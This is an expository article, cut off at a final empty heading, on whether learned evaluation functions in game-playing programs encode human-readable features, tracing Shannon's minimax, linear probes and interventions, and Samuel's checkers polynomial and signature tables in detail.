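# Whether learned evaluation functions in game-playing programs encode human-readable features

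## What an evaluation function is and what it means to read one

An evaluation function gives a game position a number that expresses how good the position is for one side. Programs that play chess, checkers, Othello or backgammon use one to compare the positions they might reach. A programmer can write the whole function by hand, but since the 1950s some programs have learned part or all of it. The programmer supplies a formula with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers from games. Some of the resulting functions fit on a page, while others are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody chose what the quantities inside these networks stand for.

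Researchers have long wanted to know whether those learned quantities match things a player could name, such as an exposed king or a weak pawn. Here, a learned quantity is readable if a person can say what it measures and that description holds up when tested. The testing matters at least as much as the label, because plausible labels are easy to invent.

### Why a program cannot simply search to the end

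In principle, a machine could play chess without estimating how good a position is. The rules force every game to end, so each position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and the machine could find out which by working backward from the end of every line of play. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, calculated how long this would take. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one of them every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

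In a few games, players can work out who will win with correct play without looking ahead. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, one can write the pile sizes in binary, one under another. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. That rule is an exact evaluation function, and a person can read all of it. Nobody knows such a rule for chess, and Shannon thought nobody ever would. A chess program therefore looks a few moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches.

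Minimax is the procedure that carries those estimates back to the present position. Suppose that White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program evaluates the nine positions that can result, with positive numbers good for White:

| White's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −7 | 0 | −7 |
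| C | −6 | +3 | +5 | −6 |

Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest number in its row. White plays A because it has the highest of these three minimums. The nine values are invented, but the three in the last column are from Shannon's diagram. Move B can lead to the best position in the table, at +9, but only if Black cooperates. Arthur Samuel made this point about needing the opponent's cooperation when he described the look-ahead of his 1959 checkers program, which learned its own weights. A deeper search repeats these two steps, taking the minimum wherever Black moves and the maximum wherever White does.

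Minimax uses only the order of the values. If a programmer doubled all nine values, or added 3 to each, the program would still play A. The absolute size of an evaluation therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a unit, which in chess is usually one pawn.

Search also affects what the evaluation function has to describe. In the middle of a queen exchange, one side is a queen ahead for a single move, and an evaluation at that moment is useless. Shannon proposed leaving captures, checks and other forcing moves to the search and evaluating only quiet positions. The evaluation function then deals mainly with lasting advantages, so a reader is unlikely to find much about tactics in it.

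### The weighted sum

For the estimate itself Shannon proposed a weighted sum. He put in rough weights of his own, wrote that experiment should settle them, and mentioned the possibility of a higher-level program that would change the terms and weights according to the results of games, though the methods he knew of did not seem practical to him. The general form is

V(s) = w1·f1(s) + w2·f2(s) + ... + wn·fn(s)

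Here s is a position and V(s) its evaluation. Each f is a feature, a measurable property of the position. Each w is a weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts and in which direction. A feature multiplied by its weight is a term.

Take a position in which White has a rook where Black has a bishop and a pawn, White has one isolated pawn and Black none, and White has 32 legal moves to Black's 26. Shannon's weights then give:

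| Feature (White minus Black) | Value | Weight | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | +1 | 5 | +5.0 |
| Bishops and knights | −1 | 3 | −3.0 |
| Pawns | −1 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Doubled, backward and isolated pawns | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Legal moves | +6 | 0.1 | +0.6 |

The sum is +1.1, an advantage of about one pawn for White. A person can see which terms produced it and how they trade off. For example, five extra legal moves make up for one weak pawn.

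Readers can still misread a weighted sum. The weight on legal moves is much smaller than the weight on rooks, but one side can easily have 30 more moves than the other, which is worth as much as a bishop. Features also overlap. A player who is a rook ahead usually has more legal moves as well, so a training procedure can divide the credit between the two in many ways and predict results about equally well. A small learned weight on mobility might only mean that training gave most of the credit to the rook term, not that mobility matters little in chess.

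A person can confidently read a feature's definition in the program, but the word players use for it may cover a good deal more. Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, observed that a skilled player's concepts are subtle and complex, and that a programmer has to reduce them to their simplest form. Shannon's "mobility", for example, is a count of legal moves, so a pointless shuffle of the king counts as much as a strong attacking move.

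### A network with one hidden layer

A neural network places a layer of unnamed quantities between the board and the final number. With one such layer the calculation has two steps:

hj = g(aj1·x1 + ... + ajm·xm + bj), for each hidden unit j

V = c1·h1 + ... + ck·hk + d

The x's are the inputs, facts about the position. Training sets the numbers a, b, c and d. The function g is fixed in advance and is not a straight line. A common choice is max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero. Without g, the two steps would be equivalent to one weighted sum of the inputs. Each h is a hidden unit, and its value for a given position is its activation.

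Two bishops show what the extra layer adds. Let x1 be 1 if White has a light-squared bishop and 0 if not, and let x2 be the same for a dark-squared bishop. Many players hold that a pair of bishops is worth more than twice a single one. No weighted sum of x1 and x2 can express this, because each bishop adds the same amount whether or not the other is on the board. Two hidden units can:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

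h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

V = 3·h1 + 0.5·h2

White gets 0 with no bishops, 3 with one and 6.5 with both. The unit h1 counts bishops, and h2 is 1 exactly when White has the pair. Anyone who labelled h2 "bishop pair" would be right. But consider a different network:

u1 = max(0, 2 − x1 − x2)

u2 = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)

V = 6.5 − 3.5·u1 + 0.5·u2

This also gives 0, 3 and 6.5. Its units measure how many bishops are missing and whether both are gone. Neither is a bishop-pair unit, but the evaluation still rewards the pair by the same amount. Networks that behave identically can therefore have hidden units that measure different things, and somebody who inspects units one at a time can miss a property that is encoded in a combination of them. Real networks have far more units and far more ways to arrange the same function.

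A person can look for meaning in a network's inputs, its weights or its hidden units. People chose and defined the inputs, but these may be too simple to be interesting. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes inputs to the chess program Stockfish that record only where a king stands in relation to another piece. The weight between an input and a hidden unit shows whether the input raises or lowers the unit's value, which is of little use until one knows what the unit does. The hidden units have no labels, and whatever the network has learned beyond its inputs passes through them.

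People write some of the features in evaluation functions, and training produces others. In a weighted sum with learned weights, people wrote every feature, so a reader can learn something new only from the weights. Some programs mix the two kinds of feature. NeuroChess, a neural-network program from 1995, took handwritten inputs such as the number of weak pawns, as Maharaj and colleagues note, and its learned layer combined them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, receives little more than the locations of the pieces and a few counts, so any richer feature inside it comes from training. The program already contains the definition of a handwritten feature, but any definition of a feature that training produced is a hypothesis.

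### Linear probes

A probe is a way to test such a hypothesis when the property may lie across many units. It starts from a concept, which McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, define as any function from positions to numbers: 1 if the player to move has the bishop pair and 0 otherwise, for example. A linear probe is then the formula

ĉ(s) = w·z(s) + b

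where z(s) is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The researcher fits w and b so that ĉ(s) comes close to the concept on a sample of positions, then scores the probe on positions kept out of the fitting.

In the second bishop network, the probe 1 − u1 + u2 equals 1 when White has both bishops and 0 otherwise, so it recovers a concept that neither unit represents alone. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) named linear classifiers of this kind "probes" and compared them to thermometers, because a probe takes a reading at some point in the network without changing it.

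For concepts with a range of values, the usual score is r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. A high score needs a baseline for comparison. The board already contains everything true of a position, so a network cannot add information about it, but a layer can put that information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out. McGrath and colleagues therefore fit the same probe to the raw input, and also fit probes to random numbers in place of a concept. Even untrained layers can help a probe; Alain and Bengio found that on handwritten digits, a network's randomly set layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. More flexible probes can also memorise their examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, reports that probes with hidden layers tend to do well even on randomly assigned labels, and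 linear ones much less so.

A probe can only test for concepts that someone has specified in advance. Sparse dictionaries don't require this. They express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, and a person must then work out what each direction means.

### Four questions for any reading

Both routes, and the plain weighted sum as well, end in a claim that some quantity measures some property. Four questions test a claim of that kind:

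1. Can a person say what the quantity measures?
2. Does that statement predict its value on new positions?
3. Does the evaluation depend on it in the way stated?
4. How much of the evaluation do the readable parts account for?

They come close to the standards researchers now propose for neural networks in general. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include human interpretability, causal validity and completeness among their evaluation criteria. They also ask for stability, meaning that a finding should hold up when somebody repeats the analysis with a different random start.

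Suppose a researcher sorts positions by the activation of one hidden unit and finds a white rook on an open file in all of the top ten. "Rook on an open file" is an answer to question 1, but a second person looking at the same ten boards might well give another. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring how far such people agree. Even if they agree, the label could be wrong, because the ten positions are a selected sample. The unit might be just as active for a rook on a half-open file, or it might respond to open files only when the enemy king is nearby. To find out, the researcher has to use the label to predict the activation on new positions, including ones where it implies a low value. The survey's similar measure for explanations is how much more often people predict a model's behaviour correctly with the explanation than without it.

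Probes fall short on question 3. If either bishop network had a third unit that recorded whether White can still castle, with an outgoing weight of zero, a probe for castling rights would score perfectly even though the evaluation ignored them. Trained networks do something like this. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a study of language networks, found that a model encoded a property even when the experimenters had distributed it as random noise unrelated to the task. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

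What can settle the matter is an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation or weight to see whether the output moves as the reading predicts. One version takes the direction w that a probe has found and removes it from the activations:

z′ = z − (z·w / ‖w‖²)·w

If the evaluation changes after the removal, the network was probably using something along that direction, although the removal may also have damaged other properties that share it. If nothing changes, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn, so a null result is weaker evidence than it seems. To affect the evaluation "in the way stated", a unit that supposedly rewards open files should raise White's evaluation when its activation goes up, and by about the amount claimed. A weighted sum needs no such experiments, because adding one to a feature changes V by exactly its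 weight.

A reading of an evaluation function can be correct but incomplete. Somebody might identify what 20 units represent, pass every test on each of them, and still have explained only a small part of a large network. A natural way to measure coverage is to predict V from the readable parts alone and report r² on new positions. However, r² can overstate how much a reading explains. Material accounts for most of the variation in any sensible evaluation across a random collection of chess positions, so a list of piece values alone may score well. But the positions that minimax compares at the end of a short search often have identical material, and the choice of move then depends on whatever the list leaves out.

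## Samuel's checkers polynomial of 1959, with named terms and learned weights

Arthur Samuel wrote checkers programs for IBM's early computers. One that could already adjust its own evaluation function appeared on television in February 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

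Samuel's evaluation function is a weighted sum of features, which he calls a polynomial. He defined every feature, so anyone with the paper can say what each one measures and calculate its value by hand. The program learned the weights, which are much harder to interpret than the features.

### The features that Samuel supplied

Samuel kept the most important feature, piece advantage, out of the learning and fixed its sign himself. It compares the two sides' material, counting a king as 3 and a man as 2, and favours trades for the side that is ahead. Samuel pointed out that with the sign reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces.

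He supplied 38 other features. Sixteen were active at any one time, and the other 22 waited in reserve. The paper's appendix defines 26 of the 38 as simple counts or conditions, of which these five are typical:

| Feature | What it counts | Whose pieces |
|---|---|---|
| KCENT (king center control) | Kings on eight central squares | The side that has just moved |
| ADV (advancement) | Men on their fifth and sixth rows, minus men on their third and fourth | The side that has just moved |
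| MOB (total mobility) | Squares that the side could move to, leaving jumps aside | The side to move |
| DENY (denial of occupancy) | MOB squares where the opponent could then capture the piece without an exchange | The side to move |
| MOBIL (undenied mobility) | MOB minus DENY, the safe squares | The side to move |

The program rates each side at the same point in that side's turn and takes the difference. A KCENT value of +1 therefore means one more central king than the opponent has.

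Each of the other 12 features is a logical combination of two simple ones. The program splits the range of each simple feature into a high part and a low part, usually at zero. Each pair yields four yes-or-no features: both high, only the first high, only the second high, and neither high. These combinations let the evaluation express an interaction that a weighted sum of the simple features would miss, as the second hidden unit does in the bishop example. Samuel calculated that 27 simple features would give 1,404 such combinations, far too many to use at once.

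### How the program set the weights

For training, the program played itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after each of its moves, while Beta kept the same polynomial for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game was stopped, Beta took over Alpha's polynomial. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark. After three black marks, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude way to move Alpha away from weights that small changes could no longer improve.

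Alpha needed some standard by which to judge its evaluations, and the only one available was the polynomial that it was trying to improve. Samuel saw the difficulty. His answer was that a score carried back from several moves ahead depends less on the quality of the polynomial than a direct evaluation of the board does. At each turn, Alpha therefore compared two scores:

delta = backed-up score of the current board − saved score of the board at Alpha's previous turn

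A positive delta suggests that the earlier score was too low, so features that raised it should get more weight and features that lowered it should get less. A negative delta suggests the opposite.

The program made these corrections indirectly. For each active feature it kept a running correlation C between the sign of the feature's contribution and the sign of delta:

C(new) = C(old) + (s − C(old)) / N

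Here s is +1 if the two signs agree and −1 if they differ. N stays at 16 until move 32, then at 32 until move 64, and so on up to a limit of 256. Because of the limit, recent experience can outweigh earlier results. Suppose delta is positive, and KCENT had contributed positively to the earlier score and ADV negatively. With N at 32, KCENT's correlation would rise from 0.40 to about 0.42, and ADV's would fall from 0.19 to about 0.15. When a correlation turned negative, the program reversed the sign of that feature's weight. It ignored very small deltas, doubled the correction when delta involved a change in material, and quadrupled it when delta indicated an almost certain win or loss.

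The feature with the largest correlation then received the maximum weight, 2^18, and the others received smaller powers of 2. After every move, the program gave a tally mark to the active feature with the lowest correlation. A feature with eight marks moved to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top replaced it. A discarded feature returned to use after about 176 moves.

A weight from this procedure reflects how often a feature's contribution had the same sign as the next change in the program's own score. It does not estimate how many men the feature is worth, or how often positions with that feature lead to a win. Samuel noted that a polynomial that only counted the squares on the board would never disagree with its own look-ahead but would be useless. He relied on the fixed piece advantage to rule this out.

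The program also calculated each feature's correlation separately, without accounting for overlap between features, so two features that measured nearly the same thing could both get large weights.

### Two series of games

Samuel began the first series of 28 games with 16 arbitrarily chosen features, all weighted equally. The program printed its leading features from time to time, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight in these samples. Two of them later returned to the top with their signs reversed, so the program penalised what it had most rewarded, or the other way round.

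| Games | Changes at the top of the list | Features involved | Alpha's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | At least 14 | 10 | 3 wins, 4 losses |
| 8–14 | At least 8 | 5 | 6 wins, 1 loss |
| 15–21 | 8 | 5 | 5 wins, 2 losses |
| 22–28 | At least 4 | 3 | 2 wins, 5 losses |

The program's play improved nonetheless. Samuel called it extremely poor in the first seven games, but by the last seven games people were describing the program as a better-than-average player. Alpha's results against Beta do not show this improvement because Beta adopted Alpha's polynomial after each loss and so improved too.

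A reader of the weights midway through this series would have learned little about checkers. But faults in the learning procedure could have caused some of the turnover, so the turnover does not by itself prove that the features were interchangeable. Samuel found that bad moves by the opponent misled the procedure, that new features took over the top places on too little evidence, and that the procedure often credited a spectacular move to the position just before it, even though earlier moves had prepared it.

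Samuel changed the procedure before the second series. When delta was positive, the program now corrected only the features whose contributions had the opposite sign to the earlier score. New features entered every 32 moves instead of every 8. If delta was too small to count, the program kept the old position and let the difference build up over several moves. Beta adopted Alpha's polynomial only after Alpha had won a majority of games.

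In the first 28 games of this series Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned against a strict comparison with the first series, partly because a programming error had disabled Beta's updates for some of the games. After 13 or 14 games the program reversed many of the weights' initial signs, and from about game 31 the leading weights were fairly stable.

### The polynomial after 42 games

The appendix prints the 12 leading terms after 42 games and 1,039 sets of adjustments:

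| Feature | Correlation | Weight | Times adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC 2 | 0.45 | −2^18 | 84 |
| KCENT | 0.40 | +2^16 | 127 |
| MOC 4 | 0.35 | −2^14 | 95 |
| MODE 3 | 0.33 | −2^13 | 210 |
| DEMMO | 0.27 | −2^11 | 132 |
| MOVE | 0.19 | +2^8 | 91 |
| ADV | 0.19 | −2^8 | 739 |
| MODE 2 | 0.19 | −2^8 | 55 |
| BACK | 0.14 | −2^6 | 6 |
| CNTR | 0.13 | +2^5 | 12 |
| THRET | 0.13 | +2^5 | 442 |
| MOC 3 | 0.10 | +2^4 | 89 |

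Six of the twelve features are logical combinations: the three MOC features, the two MODE features and DEMMO. MOC combines MOBIL with CENT, which counts a side's men on the central squares. MODE combines MOBIL with DENY, and DEMMO combines DENY with MOB.

The weights differ far more than the correlations do. Every printed power of 2 equals the correlation multiplied by 40 and rounded, so an extra 0.1 of correlation makes a weight about 16 times as large. (Samuel's stated rule uses the ratio of two correlations and would give KCENT 2^17 instead of the printed 2^16.) If every feature had the value 1, MOC 2 would outweigh the other eleven combined, by 262,144 to 93,072. Two rows hold only eight playing squares, so each side's ADV rating must lie between −8 and +8. The two ratings can differ by at most 16, so ADV can add or subtract at most 4,096, half the weight of MODE 3.

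The polynomial thus works much like a ranked list of tie-breakers, where a feature near the bottom matters only when the ones above it are tied. Samuel had something similar in mind when he wrote that terms with small weights should measure intermediate goals on the way to larger ones. A reader can easily follow the ranking but cannot convert the weights into men or kings, because the table gives no weight for piece advantage.

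### Reading the leading term

MOC 2, which has by far the largest weight, is the case where CENT is high and MOBIL is not. This follows from the appendix, which lists the four combinations as both high, only MOBIL high, only CENT high, and neither high, and names them in the order MOC 1, MOC 3, MOC 2, MOC 4.

The obvious interpretation is that the program strongly avoided having more men in the center than its opponent without also having more safe moves. A checkers player could easily explain this by saying that the central men get in each other's way.

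According to the appendix, however, the program credits every term to the side that has just moved. CENT counts that side's men, while MOBIL counts the safe squares of its opponent, the side to move. Taken literally, MOC 2 then penalises a side for having more men in the center when its *opponent* has no advantage in safe moves, which makes little sense as checkers advice.

Taken literally, the rule also gives implausible results further down the list. CNTR and THRET count the central squares and the threats available to the side to move. Both have positive weights, so a side would score higher for its opponent's control of the center and its opponent's threats. The rule does give a sensible result for KCENT, which counts the kings of the side that has just moved. One likely explanation is that the program credited the mobility and threat features to the side whose moves they count, and that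 the appendix describes this loosely. The paper does not confirm this. If the odd order of the four MOC names is a printing error, MOC 2 would stand for yet another condition, high MOBIL and low CENT.

The choice of sign convention did not affect the learning, because the learning procedure set the signs itself and would have worked with either convention. The choice matters a great deal to a reader, however, because the crowded-center explanation sounds right but contradicts the published definitions taken literally.

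The weight of BACK rests on little evidence. BACK applies when a side still holds two particular squares on its back row, known as the bridge, and the opponent has no kings. Its negative weight suggests that holding the bridge is bad, but the program had adjusted it only six times. Six ordinary agreements in a row would have brought a new feature's correlation to about 0.32, so a value of 0.14 means that the signs agreed only slightly more often than they disagreed. Samuel's 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, gives weights learned from master games, and a broader back-row feature that includes the bridge has a positive weight in five of the six phases of the game.

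The number of adjustments is not a simple guide to a term's importance either. MOC 2 had the largest weight after 84 adjustments, while ADV had a weight about a thousand times smaller after 739.

### Why redundant features make the weights ambiguous

Even with ample data and a perfect learning rule, some of these weights would have no definite meaning. The plainest case is a feature called RECAP, which has exactly the same definition as another one, EXCH. Both count the squares where a side can advance a piece and force an exchange. If EXCH has the weight p and RECAP the weight q, their joint contribution is

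p·EXCH + q·RECAP = (p + q)·EXCH

Only the sum of the weights, p + q, affects the evaluation, so weights of 8 and 0 give the same program as 4 and 4, or 16 and −8. In the last case, a reader might conclude that the chance to force an exchange counts strongly in a position's favor and also somewhat against it.

Samuel added RECAP to test how much what happens to a feature depends on when it enters the polynomial. The program discarded EXCH after 445 adjustments. RECAP is neither among the discarded features nor among the leading twelve, so the published lists do not show how the two compared.

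The mobility features overlap less obviously. Suppose that MOB, DENY and MOBIL are all active, with weights a, b and c. Since MOBIL = MOB − DENY, their joint contribution is

a·MOB + b·DENY + c·MOBIL = (a + c)·MOB + (b − c)·DENY

The evaluation depends only on a + c and b − c. For any number t, one can therefore replace a, b and c with a + t, b − t and c − t, and every position will keep its score. Here are three such sets of weights, applied to an invented position in which MOB is 5, DENY is 2 and MOBIL is 3:

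| Weight on MOB | Weight on DENY | Weight on MOBIL | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4×3 | 12 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 | 4×5 − 4×2 | 12 |
| −4 | 4 | 8 | −4×5 + 4×2 + 8×3 | 12 |

Total mobility seems irrelevant in the first row, valuable in the second and harmful in the third, but the three programs would still choose the same move in every position.

A reader can't isolate one of these weights by raising its feature alone, because in any real position an extra square in MOB must also show up in DENY or in MOBIL. But the reader can work out the effect of a change that could actually happen on the board. One more safe square raises MOB and MOBIL together and adds 4 in all three programs, while one more square where the piece would be lost raises MOB and DENY together and adds nothing. The weights therefore have to be combined to see how the evaluation values mobility.

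The logical combinations overlap in the same way. MOC 2 and MOC 4 together cover every position in which MOBIL is low. MODE 3 and MODE 4 do too, provided that the program splits MOBIL at the same point for both groups. When all four terms are active, subtracting any amount from both MOC weights and adding it to both MODE weights leaves every evaluation unchanged.

Redundancy also makes the list of discarded features a misleading guide to which ones mattered. The program dropped MOBIL after 707 adjustments, MOB after 608 and CENT after 386. But the leading term combines MOBIL with CENT, and the other five combinations in the top twelve also draw on these features.

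These relations are exact, so algebra can account for them. Most of the overlap between checkers features is looser, as with material and mobility, and how strongly two features correlate depends on which positions come up in play. Samuel later considered that two features might measure the same property without the programmer knowing it. A reader would then be unable to tell from the program's formulas that the two weights should be interpreted together.

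### Where the vocabulary came from

Samuel first tried abstract schemes that did not use checkers concepts, but none of them worked. One described a position by the moments of the white and black pieces, which measure how far the pieces lie from lines drawn across the board.

One feature Samuel kept was a second moment about the diagonal through the double corners, which he had found more or less by accident. It had nothing to do with the usual lore of checkers, so a feature can be precisely defined without matching anything players talk about.

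Many of the features are only vaguely related to what experts consider, and some expert concepts, Samuel wrote, "have eluded the writer's attempts at definition". When he wrote the sequel, he was consulting some of the best players in the world, but he found them mostly unable to put their knowledge into words, or at least into words he could program. The 38 named terms therefore include only what Samuel managed to define, and the program could not give a weight to anything else good players see on the board.

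Samuel knew that his features overlapped. He would have preferred independent ones, but he thought nobody understood checkers well enough to list them, so he included a large number and hoped that together they would cover what mattered. He did not consider the overlap a serious drawback, because he expected people to face the same situation when they applied machine learning to practical problems. That view is reasonable if the goal is to improve a program's play, but the overlap makes the learned weights hard to interpret.

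Samuel also knew of a way to avoid handwritten features, which was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. He called this the "Neural-Net Approach" and expected it to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks that people could build or simulate in 1959 were tiny. His own method needed a new program for every task, but it learned much more efficiently and ran on existing computers. He chose it for these practical reasons and did not cite readable weights as a reason.

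Later checkers networks used far less human input. In *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*, Chellapilla and Fogel used an evolutionary procedure to train networks that received only the positions of the pieces and the difference in material, and reported play competitive with human experts. The programmers still supplied the material count, the one feature that Samuel had also excluded from learning.

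Samuel wanted a middle course, in which the program would invent its own features and then weight them, but in 1959 he had no satisfactory method for doing this. He suggested that a program might build features from the theories of people who study the game, though he admitted this went against his earlier philosophy of giving it as little human knowledge as possible. In 1967 he wrote that the goal was still as far off as it had seemed in 1959. By then he was working on a different weakness of the polynomial, its assumption that one can judge a position by adding up its features separately.

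## Samuel's signature tables of 1967

Before Samuel replaced the weighted sum, he improved its training data. The 1959 program had adjusted its weights to match its own later scores. For the 1967 program, Samuel put about 250,000 positions from books of master play on magnetic tape. Most came from drawn games, and where one side won he used only the winner's moves. At each position, the program compared the book's move with every other legal move. It could study 300 to 600 moves a minute this way, but only roughly one a minute in actual games.

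### Weights learned from master games

For each feature, the program counted how the other legal moves compared with the book move. L is the number of alternatives that led to a lower value of the feature than the book move did, and H is the number that led to a higher one. Ties did not count. The weight is

C = (L − H) / (L + H)

Samuel tried various procedures and was surprised that this simple one worked best. It also gives each weight a plain meaning, which the 1959 weights lacked. A weight of 0.50 means that three-quarters of the alternatives that differed from the master's move on this feature had a lower value.

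The program learned separate weights for six phases of the game, defined by the number of pieces on the board. After about 150,000 book moves, Samuel printed the 19 largest weights for each phase, out of 31 features. Six features from his lists show how the weights changed (a dash means that the feature was not among the 19):

| Feature | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 | Phase 6 |
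|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIKE | – | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| GUARD | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.81 | – |
| KCENT | – | – | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| CENTR | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | – |
| ADVAN | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.30 | −0.32 | −0.24 |
| DIAGL | −0.21 | −0.09 | – | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

A checkers player could get some advice from this table. GUARD is +1 when a side has complete control of its back row and the opponent does not, −1 in the reverse case and 0 otherwise. In the opening, the master's move had the higher GUARD value in about two-thirds of the comparisons where the moves differed. This rose to about nine-tenths by the fifth phase, so a player should become more reluctant to give up the back row as pieces leave the board. KCENT, the count of central kings, appears on the list only from the third phase, presumably because there are few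 kings before then. If ADVAN is the 1959 advancement feature under a longer name, masters also tended to hold their men back.

DIAGL counts against a side early in the game and in its favor later. With a single set of weights for the whole game, these effects would partly cancel, and a reader might conclude that the feature hardly matters.

The largest weight in phases 2 to 4 belongs to SPIKE, which the 1967 paper does not define, so a reader can see how strongly the masters' moves favored SPIKE but not what it is. Samuel adds that most features with high weights are zero for most moves, so even a feature with a weight of 0.88 may rarely apply. As in 1959, two overlapping features can both receive full credit for the same good moves.

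Samuel found that five evaluation terms were definitely too few, but the gain from 10 to 15 was barely noticeable, and he saw no benefit beyond 20. There were even signs that many weak terms could together outweigh a good one. Using 15 terms, the program played six games against R. W. Nealey, the US blind checkers champion, drawing five and losing one. A checkers analyst picked out its six worst moves, and Samuel had the program choose again in those positions. With 20 terms it did no better, but with 10 it chose clearly better moves in two of the six.

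### One table for five features

The 1959 program had allowed for interactions between pairs of features. Samuel now thought interactions among three or more mattered, but there were far too many to list as separate terms.

Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, proposed the first compromise that worked. *A New Machine-Learning Technique Applied to the Game of Checkers* (Griffith, 1966) refined Samuel's learning process, and Samuel credits Griffith with the initial form of the signature table. In an early version, the program sorted 31 features into eight groups of five, with some features in more than one group. It reduced each feature to three values: +1 if the side is ahead in that respect, −1 if it is behind and 0 if the two sides are equal. Each group had a table with one entry for every possible combination of values, or 3^5 = 243 entries. The program looked up one number in each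 table and added them.

Samuel's example group is ANGLE, CENTER, OREO, GUARD and KCENT, which all concern control of the king row and the center. The signature "+ − 0 − −" describes a side that is ahead on ANGLE, level on OREO and behind on the other three. The table holds one number for that combination. For the opponent, every sign is reversed, giving "− + 0 + +", and the value should be reversed too. The table therefore needs only 122 entries if the program treats both sides alike.

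Suppose that the entry for "+ − 0 − −" is −0.40, and that winning control of the back row, which changes GUARD from − to +, raises it to 0.10. With more central kings than the opponent, the same side might gain only 0.05 from the same change. A table can hold both facts, whereas a weighted sum would have to give GUARD the same value in each case. (The numbers are invented.)

The program filled in the entries from book moves by keeping two counts for each signature, A and D. If a position offered n moves besides the book move, the signature that the book move led to got n points in A, and each rejected move added one point to D for its own signature. The entry is then

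C = (A − D) / (A + D)

For example, a signature might result once from a book move with eight alternatives and later from two rejected moves in another position. A is then 8 and D is 2, so the entry is 0.6. If all nine moves in a position lead to the same signature, A and D should rise equally, and both rise by 8, because the choice of move provides no evidence about that signature.

### Three levels of tables

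Griffith's version still added up the groups as if they were independent. Samuel replaced the addition with further tables. In the arrangement he tested most fully, 27 features form nine groups of three. Each group has one feature with three possible values, one with five and one with seven, so its table needs 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 entries.

| Level | Tables | What the program looks up | Entries per table | Total entries |
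|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Three features | 105 | 945 |
| 2 | 3 | Three level-1 results, each cut to 5 values | 125 | 375 |
| 3 | 1 | Three level-2 results, each cut to 7 values | 343 | 343 |

That makes 1,663 entries for each phase and 9,978 for the whole game, compared with the 114 weights that Samuel printed for the polynomial. A single table for all 27 features would have needed 105^9 entries, more than 10^18.

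To reduce the results to a few values, the program left zeros unchanged, ranked the positive and negative entries separately, and divided each ranking into groups of equal size. With five levels, +2 means that an entry is in the upper half of the positive entries in its table, and +1 means that it is in the lower half.

### What a reader can still follow

The inputs are as readable as before, except that a feature loses detail when it has only three possible values. A person can also read a single entry in a level-1 table, which records how strongly masters preferred moves that led to that combination of features. The whole calculation for any position can be followed through its 13 lookups.

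A feature's general worth is much harder to state. Suppose one more central king moves a side from an entry of 0.31 to one of 0.42. If both are in the upper half of the positive entries, the result is +2 either way and the final score does not change. If the boundary lies between them, the result goes from +1 to +2, and the program looks up a different entry at level 2. That entry may be higher or lower, because the procedure does not require more of a good feature to produce a better score. For a feature with three values, the effect depends on the other two features in its group (35 combinations), two other level-1 results (25) and two other level-2 results (49). That makes 42,875 settings in all, whereas the polynomial had one number for the feature's worth in each phase.

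The entries in the level-2 tables have no definitions. An entry for "+2, 0, −1" applies whenever one group of features looks good, another neutral and a third slightly bad, but dozens of board situations can produce each of those results. Giving the entry a meaning would require a name for what each group measures, and Samuel formed the groups largely by guesswork. He could argue for putting related features together, so that a table could capture their interaction, or for separating them, since two features that measured the same property without his knowing it would add nothing to each other in one table. His experiments to measure dependence between features were inconclusive.

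The meaning of these entries also shifted during training. As the level-1 tables changed, the same board could produce different results, and the program would then add that board's counts to a different level-2 entry. A finished entry could therefore include counts from positions that would no longer lead to it.

Even after 100,000 positions from book games, certain signatures had never occurred, so the program estimated their entries. It reversed the sign of the opposite signature's entry, borrowed from a neighboring phase of the game, or assumed that one feature had a simple additive effect. In the last case, a reader who found that the feature acted independently of the others would be seeing Samuel's assumption, not something the program had learned.

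### Agreement with the masters' moves

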